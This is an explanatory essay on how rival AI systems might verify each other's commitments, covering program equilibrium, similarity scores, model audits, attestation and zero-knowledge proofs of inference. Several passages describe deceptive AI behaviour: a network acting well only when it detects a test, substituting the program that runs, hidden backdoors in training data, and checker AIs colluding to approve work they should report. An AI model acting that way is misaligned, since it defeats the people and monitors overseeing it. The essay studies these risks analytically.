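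An owner can protect some secrets by showing rivals only the component that enforces an agreement. A rival that can read the repaired `pay` function, and can be sure that all payments go through it, doesn't need to know what the owner plans to buy. This works for promises about a few definite actions, such as never launching an attack without notice. For a promise to negotiate in good faith, the rival would need to read the part of the system that chooses what to ask for, which also contains the owner's secrets.

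## What a rival can learn from a neural network

If a large neural network chooses what a superintelligence asks for, a rival could have every weight and still be unable to prove that the superintelligence will negotiate in good faith. DupocBot would defect against such a network because it could not find a proof of cooperation. A rival that wants a deal therefore has to rely on weaker evidence. It can run a copy of the network, measure how similar the network is to its own, study the network's internal parts, or collect statistics from tests.

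### Running a copy

A rival that has the whole network can run it to find out what it will do, and then do the same:

```
def copy_bot(their_program):
    return their_program(copy_bot)
```

This program runs its opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against `copy_bot` and makes whatever move the opponent makes. But two players who both submitted it would wait for ever, because the first program would run the second, which would run the first again, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small chance of cooperating without looking:

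```
def grounded_bot(their_program):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return their_program(grounded_bot)
```

Here `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, and `epsilon`, usually written ε, is a small probability. If `epsilon` is 0.1, the program cooperates 10% of the time without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

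When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, but each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain. There is always a first level, a second with probability 0.9, a third with probability 0.81, and so on, so the average number of levels is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 1/ε if the chance of ending is ε. Only about one game in 200 goes beyond 50 levels. The program at the deepest level cooperates, and each program above copies the one below it, so both players always cooperate.

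Using `grounded_bot` doesn't require understanding how the opponent works, which Cooper and colleagues give as a reason to prefer simulation to proof when the opponent is a large neural network. However, simulation takes computation, and in Filan's (2026) interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld agrees that a very small ε wastes a lot of it as the programs simulate each other back and forth. He suggests that a clever compiler could recognise this pattern and skip most of the runs. That would be harder if each run involved a superintelligence thinking through a whole negotiation.

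### Making defection unprofitable

The chance of cooperating outright, ε, must not be too large, or opponents will exploit it. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), an opponent that always defects gets 5 points when `grounded_bot` cooperates outright and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3, so always defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 1/2. When ε is 0.1, always defecting earns an average of only 1.4.

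An opponent that randomises its moves can do better. It and its simulated copy draw their random numbers separately, so the copy may cooperate in a game where the real opponent defects. If an opponent that used to cooperate every time starts to defect in a small fraction d of games, it gains 2 points whenever it defects against a cooperator, or about 2d points per game on average. But its simulated copy also defects in a fraction d of games, and `grounded_bot` copies the simulated move unless it has cooperated outright. The opponent therefore faces defection in an extra fraction (1 − ε)d of games, and loses about 3 points in each.

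The change is unprofitable if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε must be at most 1/3. This limit also rules out gains from larger amounts of defection. When ε is 0.4, which is above this limit, always defecting earns only 2.6, but cooperating five times out of six earns about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 points for honest cooperation. The gap between the two limits depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which both limits are 2/3.

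The same note proves that `grounded_bot` and DupocBot cooperate with each other, although `grounded_bot` relies on simulation and DupocBot on proof. Against DupocBot, `grounded_bot` either cooperates or copies DupocBot's move. So if DupocBot cooperates, `grounded_bot` does too, and by Löb's theorem this lets DupocBot find a proof that `grounded_bot` cooperates. PrudentBot needs a small change, because it requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, and `grounded_bot` occasionally cooperates with such a program. These proofs are possible because `grounded_bot` is three readable lines. If an opaque network made the decision, DupocBot would still find no proof.

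`grounded_bot` also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it earns 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Oesterheld answers in the interview that a strategic opponent might have chosen its program at random from several. One of these always cooperates, and another cooperates only with players that cooperate with the first. A player that defects against the first will then lose points whenever it meets the second. This is a good reason to cooperate with a program that always cooperates if a careful opponent chose it, but not if the opponent simply wrote a bad program.

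### More than two players

With three players, each program has two others to run. If ε is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so ten levels down there would be about 357 runs, and the process might never stop. A program could instead run one of the others, chosen at random. But if player 2 defected in that run, the result would not show whether player 2 had defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

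Cooper and colleagues solved this in 2024 by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The programs act as if they were playing a repeated game, and the position of the first number below ε determines how many rounds have already taken place. If there have been none, a program moves at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players in every earlier round, giving each simulation a shortened list. The lists keep shrinking, so the simulations eventually stop, and the program can check the whole history to see who defected first.

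With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any average scores possible in the game, provided that each player gets more than the lowest score the others could force on them. Without shared random numbers, they can still sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, but Cooper and colleagues proved that they cannot sustain every outcome that programs can sustain by comparing their texts, as CliqueBot does.

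All these results assume that the simulated opponent receives exactly the same inputs as the real one, and so cannot tell whether it is being simulated. To simulate a real network, a rival would need its weights, its tools and its memory of earlier events, and would have to imitate its surroundings convincingly. A network that recognised the simulation could cooperate in it, then defect in the real game and collect 5 points.

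### Measuring similarity

Sometimes a rival can't get a system's weights but knows how similar that system is to its own. The two companies may have built their agents on the same model, or a third party they both trust may have compared the agents. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which neither side learns anything else about the other. Each owner submits a policy, which receives one number measuring how different the two policies are and then chooses a move.

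In the simplest example, each policy receives a number equal to the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. A policy cooperates if its number is no higher than its threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The first policy therefore cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

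If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both policies always cooperate. If the first owner tries to gain by lowering its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so the first policy cooperates 80% of the time and the second 90%. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first owner's average score falls from 3 to 2.9. Defecting more often makes the two policies less alike, which makes the other policy defect more often too. But there are other equilibria. In one, both thresholds are 0.5 and each side cooperates only half the time. In another, both sides always defect.

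Letting programs read each other can sustain very unequal bargains, and relying on similarity instead can avoid this. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in games like this one, the best equilibria give both sides the same score if the measure of similarity rates exact copies as most alike and a few further conditions hold. An owner who was getting less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

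They also tried the idea on small neural networks, in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating is itself a complicated skill. They first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, which taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. The networks then took turns training against each other, each trained only to raise its own score. Partial cooperation emerged in 26 of 28 pairs, compared with none of the 26 pairs that skipped the first stage. On a scale where full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5, the pairs that went through both stages averaged about −2.77, so they lost much of their early cooperation.

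### Similarity scores that mean nothing

Language models often cooperate more when told that another player is similar to them, even without special training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. When the instructions did not mention similarity, all the newer models defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of games, and less often as the score rose further.

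Causal decision theorists have a serious argument for defecting even at 100%. One player's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does. According to evidential decision theory, if two players nearly always choose alike, one player's decision to cooperate is strong evidence that the other will too, which is a good reason to cooperate.

Suppose that a player expects its opponent to make the same move as its own with probability X and the opposite move otherwise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3X on average and defecting earns X + 5(1 − X), so on the evidential view cooperating is better if X is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some of the models reasoned roughly like this, though more often they assumed that an opponent that did not match their move would defect.

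The threshold game avoids this dispute because the decision it models is the owner's. An owner who submits a less cooperative policy causes the measured difference to grow, which causes the other policy to defect more. Even a causal decision theorist would therefore choose the cooperative threshold, as long as the measured difference accurately reflects the policies.

That condition is the weak point in practice. Kundu and colleagues gave five models similarity scores and told them which test each score supposedly came from. Some of these supposed tests were just die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to scores from tests of moral reasoning. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%.

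The models also judged similarity poorly. When they read each other's answers and reasoning, they rated each other as highly similar even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which their answers often differed. A rival could therefore trick a gullible system into cooperating by faking a similarity score or by presenting its reasoning in a familiar style.

Even a genuine similarity score has limits. Two systems that always defect are perfectly similar, so similarity is reassuring only to a rival that knows how its own system would behave, and it may not know if that system is also an opaque network. Two agents with the same weights may also give the same answers to thousands of exam questions but pursue opposite goals in a negotiation, because different owners have given them instructions.

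### How much each side needs to know

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information players had about each other and measured the effect on cooperation. The players were eight short programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program received a list showing how likely each of the eight was to be its opponent, but not the opponent's code.

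Each program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. Suppose DupocBot's list gives a probability of 0.6 to programs it can prove will cooperate with it and 0.4 to others. DupocBot will cooperate if its caution is 0.5 and defect if its caution is 0.8.

Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes. At 0, the list is the same whoever the opponent is, and at 1 it identifies the opponent with certainty. One version of the experiment makes programs that behave alike easy to confuse, and the other makes programs with similar code easy to confuse. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. They also ran population simulations like those described earlier.

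Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs that behave alike could be confused with each other and caution was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed much less transparency. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough in this version, and 0.07 was enough in the version based on similar code. With caution at 1, full cooperation required full transparency.

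The programs could cooperate while knowing less than half of what there was to know, which is encouraging. But the opponent was always one of eight known programs, whereas a rival's network could be any of a vast number. Nobody knows how to measure what share of that uncertainty an inspector has removed. The sharp thresholds also depend on an assumption about pairings whose outcome nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single level above which it always does.

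Duclaux and colleagues proved that players gain nothing from knowing about each other's programs if each can swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. A rival might know which company trained a network, how large it is and how it writes, but all of this could stay the same if the owner retrained the network to break its agreements.

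More cooperation between AIs is not always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems assigned to check one another's work. If those systems know enough about each other, they may be able to collude and approve work they should have reported.

### Chinese models under American inspection

Companies and governments already have full descriptions of some rivals' networks, because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Goodfire, the American company behind the neuron audits described earlier, needed no permission to study Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and judged that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function. Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, says the results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

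An analyst with the weights can follow up a puzzling result in ways that someone who can only send questions cannot. In a leading language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to the letters "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some text in Bengali. He suspected that it was responding to an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. When he translated the Bengali, it fitted the same pattern.

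Audits like these show what many of a model's parts respond to, and an analyst can check the findings by experiment. But someone negotiating with an agent built on Qwen would want to know whether it would break a promise if it stood to gain. That depends on how many neurons work together in a situation that may never have come up before, and nobody can yet infer this from a list of what each neuron does.

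The US government has studied Chinese models mostly by testing what they do. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that they censored some content. CAISI later judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

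CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model failed to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The comparison models with the strongest hacking skills succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and their estimate of its overall ability relied on a single benchmark. Moonshot has since released the weights, so other researchers can now test the model more fully.

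A rival state can use such results to judge how strong a model is, how easily criminals could misuse it and which subjects its developer has taught it to avoid. The results are much less useful for deciding whether to trust the model, because a state could know that it is eight months behind the leading model without knowing whether it would keep an agreement.

### What tests can miss

Enough tests can provide evidence about a network's trustworthiness as well as its ability. Suppose a rival puts a copy of a network through 3,000 negotiations, picked at random from the kind it will really face, and the network never cheats. If it cheated once in 1,000 negotiations on average, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so the rival can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the rival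 would need about 3 million tests without any cheating.

A rival with the weights might be able to run that many tests, since it can run many copies at once. Making the tests representative is much harder. The betrayals that matter most would happen in unusual circumstances, for example when one side was about to gain a decisive military advantage, and nobody has a collection of such moments to sample from. A network that behaves well in 3 million small deals may behave differently in a deal that would leave it with no need to make any more.

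The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues applies here too. A tester sees only how a network behaves on the test inputs, so the owner could change its behaviour on any other input without the tester noticing. Testing can deter cheating only if the network can't distinguish real situations from tests. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the tendency of some AI models to suspect they are being tested.

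A model that says it suspects a test may not be able to tell tests from real use, because it might be just as suspicious in real use. A network that always suspected a test would have a reason to behave well all the time, and `grounded_bot` depends on this kind of uncertainty. The danger is a network that can tell when it is being tested and when it is not. A rival with the weights could look for this by replaying records of real negotiations to a copy and comparing its suspicions with those it has in invented negotiations. But there are no records to replay for a crisis that has not happened yet.

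Studying a network's internal parts might reveal behaviour that tests miss. But theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some hidden behaviours are infeasible to detect even for someone who has all the weights.

A superintelligence may be far better than people at inspecting neural networks. It could invent more convincing test situations, and it might find the concepts that make a tangled network readable, as exponents did for networks that perform modular multiplication. It could also negotiate with a copy of its rival, then reset the copy to an earlier point and try a different offer, without the copy remembering the first attempt.

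These abilities would help most where people fail because they lack knowledge or time. They would help less where detection needs an infeasible amount of computation, unless the inspector found a flaw in the cryptographic assumptions. The inspected network may also be superintelligent, and its owner may have prepared it for inspection. A superintelligence could probably learn a lot about Qwen3-32B, which is much simpler than itself, but that is weak evidence of how well it could understand an equal.

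An owner who wanted agreements with rivals could make its network easier to inspect. A change of architecture alone made Cammarata's image networks far more interpretable. If similar changes work for much larger networks, rivals could require them before making a deal, just as the recipient of proof-carrying code requires a proof.

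## Whether the design shown is the design that runs

An owner could show a rival one system and run another, and could do this as easily with a readable program as with a neural network. Making networks easier to inspect would not protect the rival against such a swap. With either design, the owner might also refuse to show the system at all.

Suppose that an agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. It sends its rival the text of DupocBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other side will, but it actually runs this program:

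```
def running(their_code):
    return "defect"
```

The rival proves that DupocBot will cooperate, and therefore cooperates. The agent gets 5 points and the rival gets 0. The proof is correct, but a different program chose the agent's move. Studying the text more closely would not help the rival, because an honest agent would have sent the same text.

The rival therefore needs other evidence to estimate the probability h that the agent really runs DupocBot. Cooperating earns the rival 3 points if the agent does and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 3h. Defecting earns 1 point either way, so cooperating is better if h is above 1/3. This threshold rises with the harm from betrayal, to about 98% if the rival would lose 100 points instead of getting 0.

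The LessWrong post *How could AIs see each other's source code* asks how a running system could prove what code it runs now, or will run later. Max H answers that what code a system runs is a fact about the world like any other. An inspector could attach instruments to the processor, copy its memory and identify the program, though Max H admits that this is not realistic for the hardware that runs today's AI. PaulK suggests letting each side check the other's logs at any time, but points out that logs can show that certain code is running without showing that nothing else is.

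To rule out hidden programs, the rival would have to know how much computing power the agent has. If the agent has 1,000 processors and the agreed program needs 600, the rival could demand that the other 400 work constantly on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. A commenter objected that an agent with a faster method than its rival expected would still have processors to spare. An honest agent would also have no spare capacity to defend itself.

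### When refusing inspection is suspicious

An honest owner may have good reasons to refuse inspection, because inspection can expose faults, bargaining limits and methods that took years to develop. The rival keeps this knowledge even if the talks fail.

The main reason to accept such checks is that some deals may be open only to systems that rivals have checked. Developers also have their own reasons. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version of a model is running as commercially useful and feasible with current methods. An auditor could tell whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated, and a developer could find out whether an insider had tampered with the model.

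A rival can learn from an AI's refusal to be inspected. Suppose three AIs keep 90%, 60% and 30% of their promises, and a rival knows these figures but not which AI is which. If all three refuse inspection, the rival expects each to keep 60%, so the most reliable AI gains by accepting. The rival then expects 45% from each of the other two, so the second AI also gains by accepting. The rival can then infer that the AI still refusing is the one that keeps 30%.

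This argument assumes that inspection is accurate and has no drawbacks. Suppose instead that one system in five is dishonest and that dishonest systems always refuse inspection. If 10% of honest systems also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of dishonesty from 20% to 71%. If 90% of honest systems refuse because they have secrets to protect, the chance rises only to 22%. A method of inspection that revealed fewer secrets would therefore make refusal stronger evidence of dishonesty.

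The argument also assumes that each AI knows how reliable it is. The owner of a readable program may have a proof to show, but the owner of a large network may not know whether the network would keep a promise under pressure, so a refusal might reflect that uncertainty.

### Hardware that attests to its software

One remedy for substitution, called attestation, uses a chip with a secret key that the software running on it cannot read. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if the program did. It signs the hash together with a random number that the rival has just sent, which prevents the owner from reusing an old signature. The rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and checks that the hash matches the program it analysed.

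Attestation works equally well for a program's text and a file of weights, since anyone can compute a hash of either. It can show a rival that the network on the chip is the one it studied, but it doesn't help the rival understand that network.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that attestation only moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer. The rival has to rely on the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software, and the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. Two companies might both trust a manufacturer, but two states might not if one of them could force the manufacturer to sign something false. A superintelligence would also possess the chip and could try to extract the key, with which it could sign anything.

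Even a perfect attestation chip shows only which program is running on that chip. An owner could run DupocBot on the attested chip while another computer made the moves. In a game, the rival can prevent this by accepting only moves signed by the attested program. The same method works for payments, because a bank can refuse an unsigned order, but not for an invasion, because soldiers can cross a border without a signed order.

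### Proving which network gave an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, avoid the need to trust a manufacturer. The owner first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the owner to one set of weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the owner sends a proof that the committed network produced it. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

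Checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. Many proof systems turn the computation into equations between polynomials and then test them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 or less can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the test uses a point chosen at random from 10¹⁸ numbers, a false equation between two such polynomials passes with a probability of at most 1,000 / 10¹⁸, or one in a million billion.

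Producing the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from a network with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, because proving one pass through a network of 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. This estimate is too high, since a provider can finish the answer first and then prove a single pass over all of it. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At that rate, proving the 2,000-token answer would take about 13 minutes.

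The overhead of proving inference has since fallen sharply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed zkLLM on a smaller network. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) compares FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf, on the same network.

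| Proof system | Network | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Infobae |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | Help Net Security |

FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. That is too much to use it on every message, but it is practical for important ones. Its proofs take about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

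A rival could use such proofs to test a network without obtaining its weights. It could send 3,000 trial negotiations of up to 1,024 tokens each, and one GPU could generate proofs for all the answers in about eight hours. The rival would then know that a single network had given every answer, and could demand the same proof when the real negotiation began. However, the network might still be able to distinguish the trials from the real negotiation.

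Infobae lists FlashProve's limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, hides the weights but not the architecture, and may leak information through the time a proof takes. Its proofs also cover a version of the network that uses whole-number arithmetic and chooses words without randomness, so its answers might not match those of the version a company normally runs.

Song tries to remove this last restriction by checking random samples of the computation that the provider actually ran. By default, the method takes 105 samples from each of three pools. If half of the work in a pool is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, which is negligible even after a huge number of attempts. But the guarantee holds only when at least half of the work in a pool is wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth requires 691 samples per pool, or about 6.6 times as much checking.

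Song designed these checks to catch a provider who saves money by secretly running a cheaper model, which changes nearly all of the computation. A rival in a treaty negotiation has more to fear from a small change, such as one that deletes the word "not", and Song expressly does not promise that the checks will catch such changes. The proof also shows only that the provider has a record of a correct computation that leads to this answer, not which machine did what. An owner could therefore have the committed network write a promise, attach a valid proof, and let another system decide whether to keep the promise.

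Zero-knowledge proofs could do more for a readable program than for a large neural network. Checking a formal proof is itself a computation, so an owner could in principle prove that it holds a valid formal proof about a committed program without revealing either the program or the formal proof. For example, a rival could learn that the program never pays more than 500 euros at a time, but nothing else about it. The owner of a large network has no formal proof that the network acts in good faith.

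### Building a new system together

Two AIs that could not verify each other might still be able to verify a new AI they build together. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two corporations, which can either trade, with the expense of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, after which managers may pursue their own interests. AIs could merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and assets to it. Dai thought that checking the new AI during construction would be much easier than checking what an existing AI runs.

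The two AIs could fight over the weights in that average. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the first AI and nothing to the second, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. With equal weights, the plan scores 5 and the compromise 7, so the new AI chooses the compromise. If the first AI's utility has a weight of 0.8, the plan scores 8 and the compromise still scores 7, so the new AI chooses the plan. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that greater intelligence does not remove this problem, and that human developers may be better placed to settle it early, while nobody knows which terms will favour whom.

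Commenters on *How could AIs see each other's source code* disagreed about whether joint construction solves the substitution problem. One argued that it helps to build on neutral ground, where neither side controls the surroundings or has to open its own system to the other. Another replied that the original problem remains, since either side could secretly build a second agent or fail to switch itself off. Both have a point, since neutral ground makes the new system easier to check, but neither side can prove that it has handed over everything. Transferring assets in 100 equal steps would limit what a side could gain by stopping early, but only for assets that the other side knows about.

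*Building trusted third parties* proposes a way to check the hardware. Alice supplies a machine that can copy itself. In each generation, Bob takes one copy apart to inspect it and lets another produce the next generation. Alice can't predict which copy he will open, so each round halves her chance of getting a hidden cheat through. If honesty earns her 1 point and successful cheating earns 5, then trying to cheat through ten rounds earns her an average of 5/1,024, or about 0.005 points. The plan assumes that neither side is far ahead in technology and that the machine can't remove its malicious parts when an inspection begins.

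Taking a machine apart shows whether it matches its design, but both sides also need to understand the design. They could go through a readable program line by line and require proofs about it. With a network, they could agree on the training code and data, and in principle each could repeat the training to confirm the weights. That would prevent either side from swapping in another network, but it wouldn't show them exactly what the network had learned. One side might also have taught the network a hidden behaviour by slipping examples into the data.

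In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people should not rely on such laws for protection. Dai also argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer design at a disadvantage. Both conclusions depend on merging being easy, and nobody has shown how two large networks would specify the utility functions to be averaged.

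### A readable delegate for an opaque mind

Delegation requires much less than a merger, because an AI leaves only one decision to a small program that its rival can read and keeps everything else to itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives delegates with auditable instructions as an example of how AIs might make credible commitments.

Suppose that two large networks run rival fishing fleets on the same lake. The fish will survive if each fleet sends out 10 boats a day, but either fleet would earn more by sending 40. Each network appoints this delegate:

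```
def boats_allowed(their_code):
    if their_code == my_code:
        return 10
    return 40
```

Each harbour has a gate that lets out only as many boats as its delegate allows. Neither side can analyse the other's network, but each can read the other's four-line delegate and see that 10 boats will leave if both delegates are the same. The networks themselves can be completely different. Either side can copy the other's delegate, so the requirement of identical text, which was hopeless for two whole minds, is easy to meet here.

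One of the networks might have the hidden goal of emptying the lake, but this would not matter as long as its boats could leave only through the gate. Rivals can therefore inspect its commitment even if they cannot inspect the network itself. However, the delegate limits only the number of boats, so the network could still use larger nets or poison the water.

The gate binds the network to the delegate's decision only if the network cannot replace the delegate, override the gate or act through a channel that bypasses it. Otherwise, the delegate's output is only advice. The rival therefore has to inspect the gate and check for other channels, which is still much easier than inspecting billions of weights. A short program can also run on a simple chip that both sides can examine, whereas a large network needs far more complicated hardware.

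If the maker is a readable program, the rival may be able to prove from its code that every order to a boat passes through the delegate. If the maker is a network, the rival cannot prove this, so whatever stops the maker from bypassing the delegate has to be outside the network, in locks, keys or other people's control of the boats.

Where no gate is possible, a deposit might deter cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who betrays a cooperator gains 2 points. If the other side detects one betrayal in four, the deposit must exceed 8 points to deter betrayal. A smart contract, a program that runs on many independent computers so that no single owner can alter it, could hold the deposit. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues note in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that such devices already coordinate trading programs with up to billions of dollars at stake.

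They also describe the weaknesses. A contract can run as written and still act on false information, for instance if someone misreports the number of boats. The operators who decide the order of transactions can read other people's transactions and insert their own ahead of them. Penalties also work badly when one breach can bring an enormous gain, so no deposit would deter a superintelligence that could win permanent control of the lake, and everything else, by cheating once.

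A human override can also weaken the commitment. If the fleet's owner can open the gate by hand in an emergency, the rival has to trust the owner as well as the delegate. Removing the override would make the promise more credible, but then nobody could correct a mistake in the delegate.

With delegates, as with other readable programs, both sides may commit too early. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each bind a delegate to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. An AI could promise to drop its demand if the two clashed, but its rival would then have a reason to demand more. The group is studying agreements that would make such clashes less destructive, for example by having both sides accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The loser would need to be firmly bound to that result.
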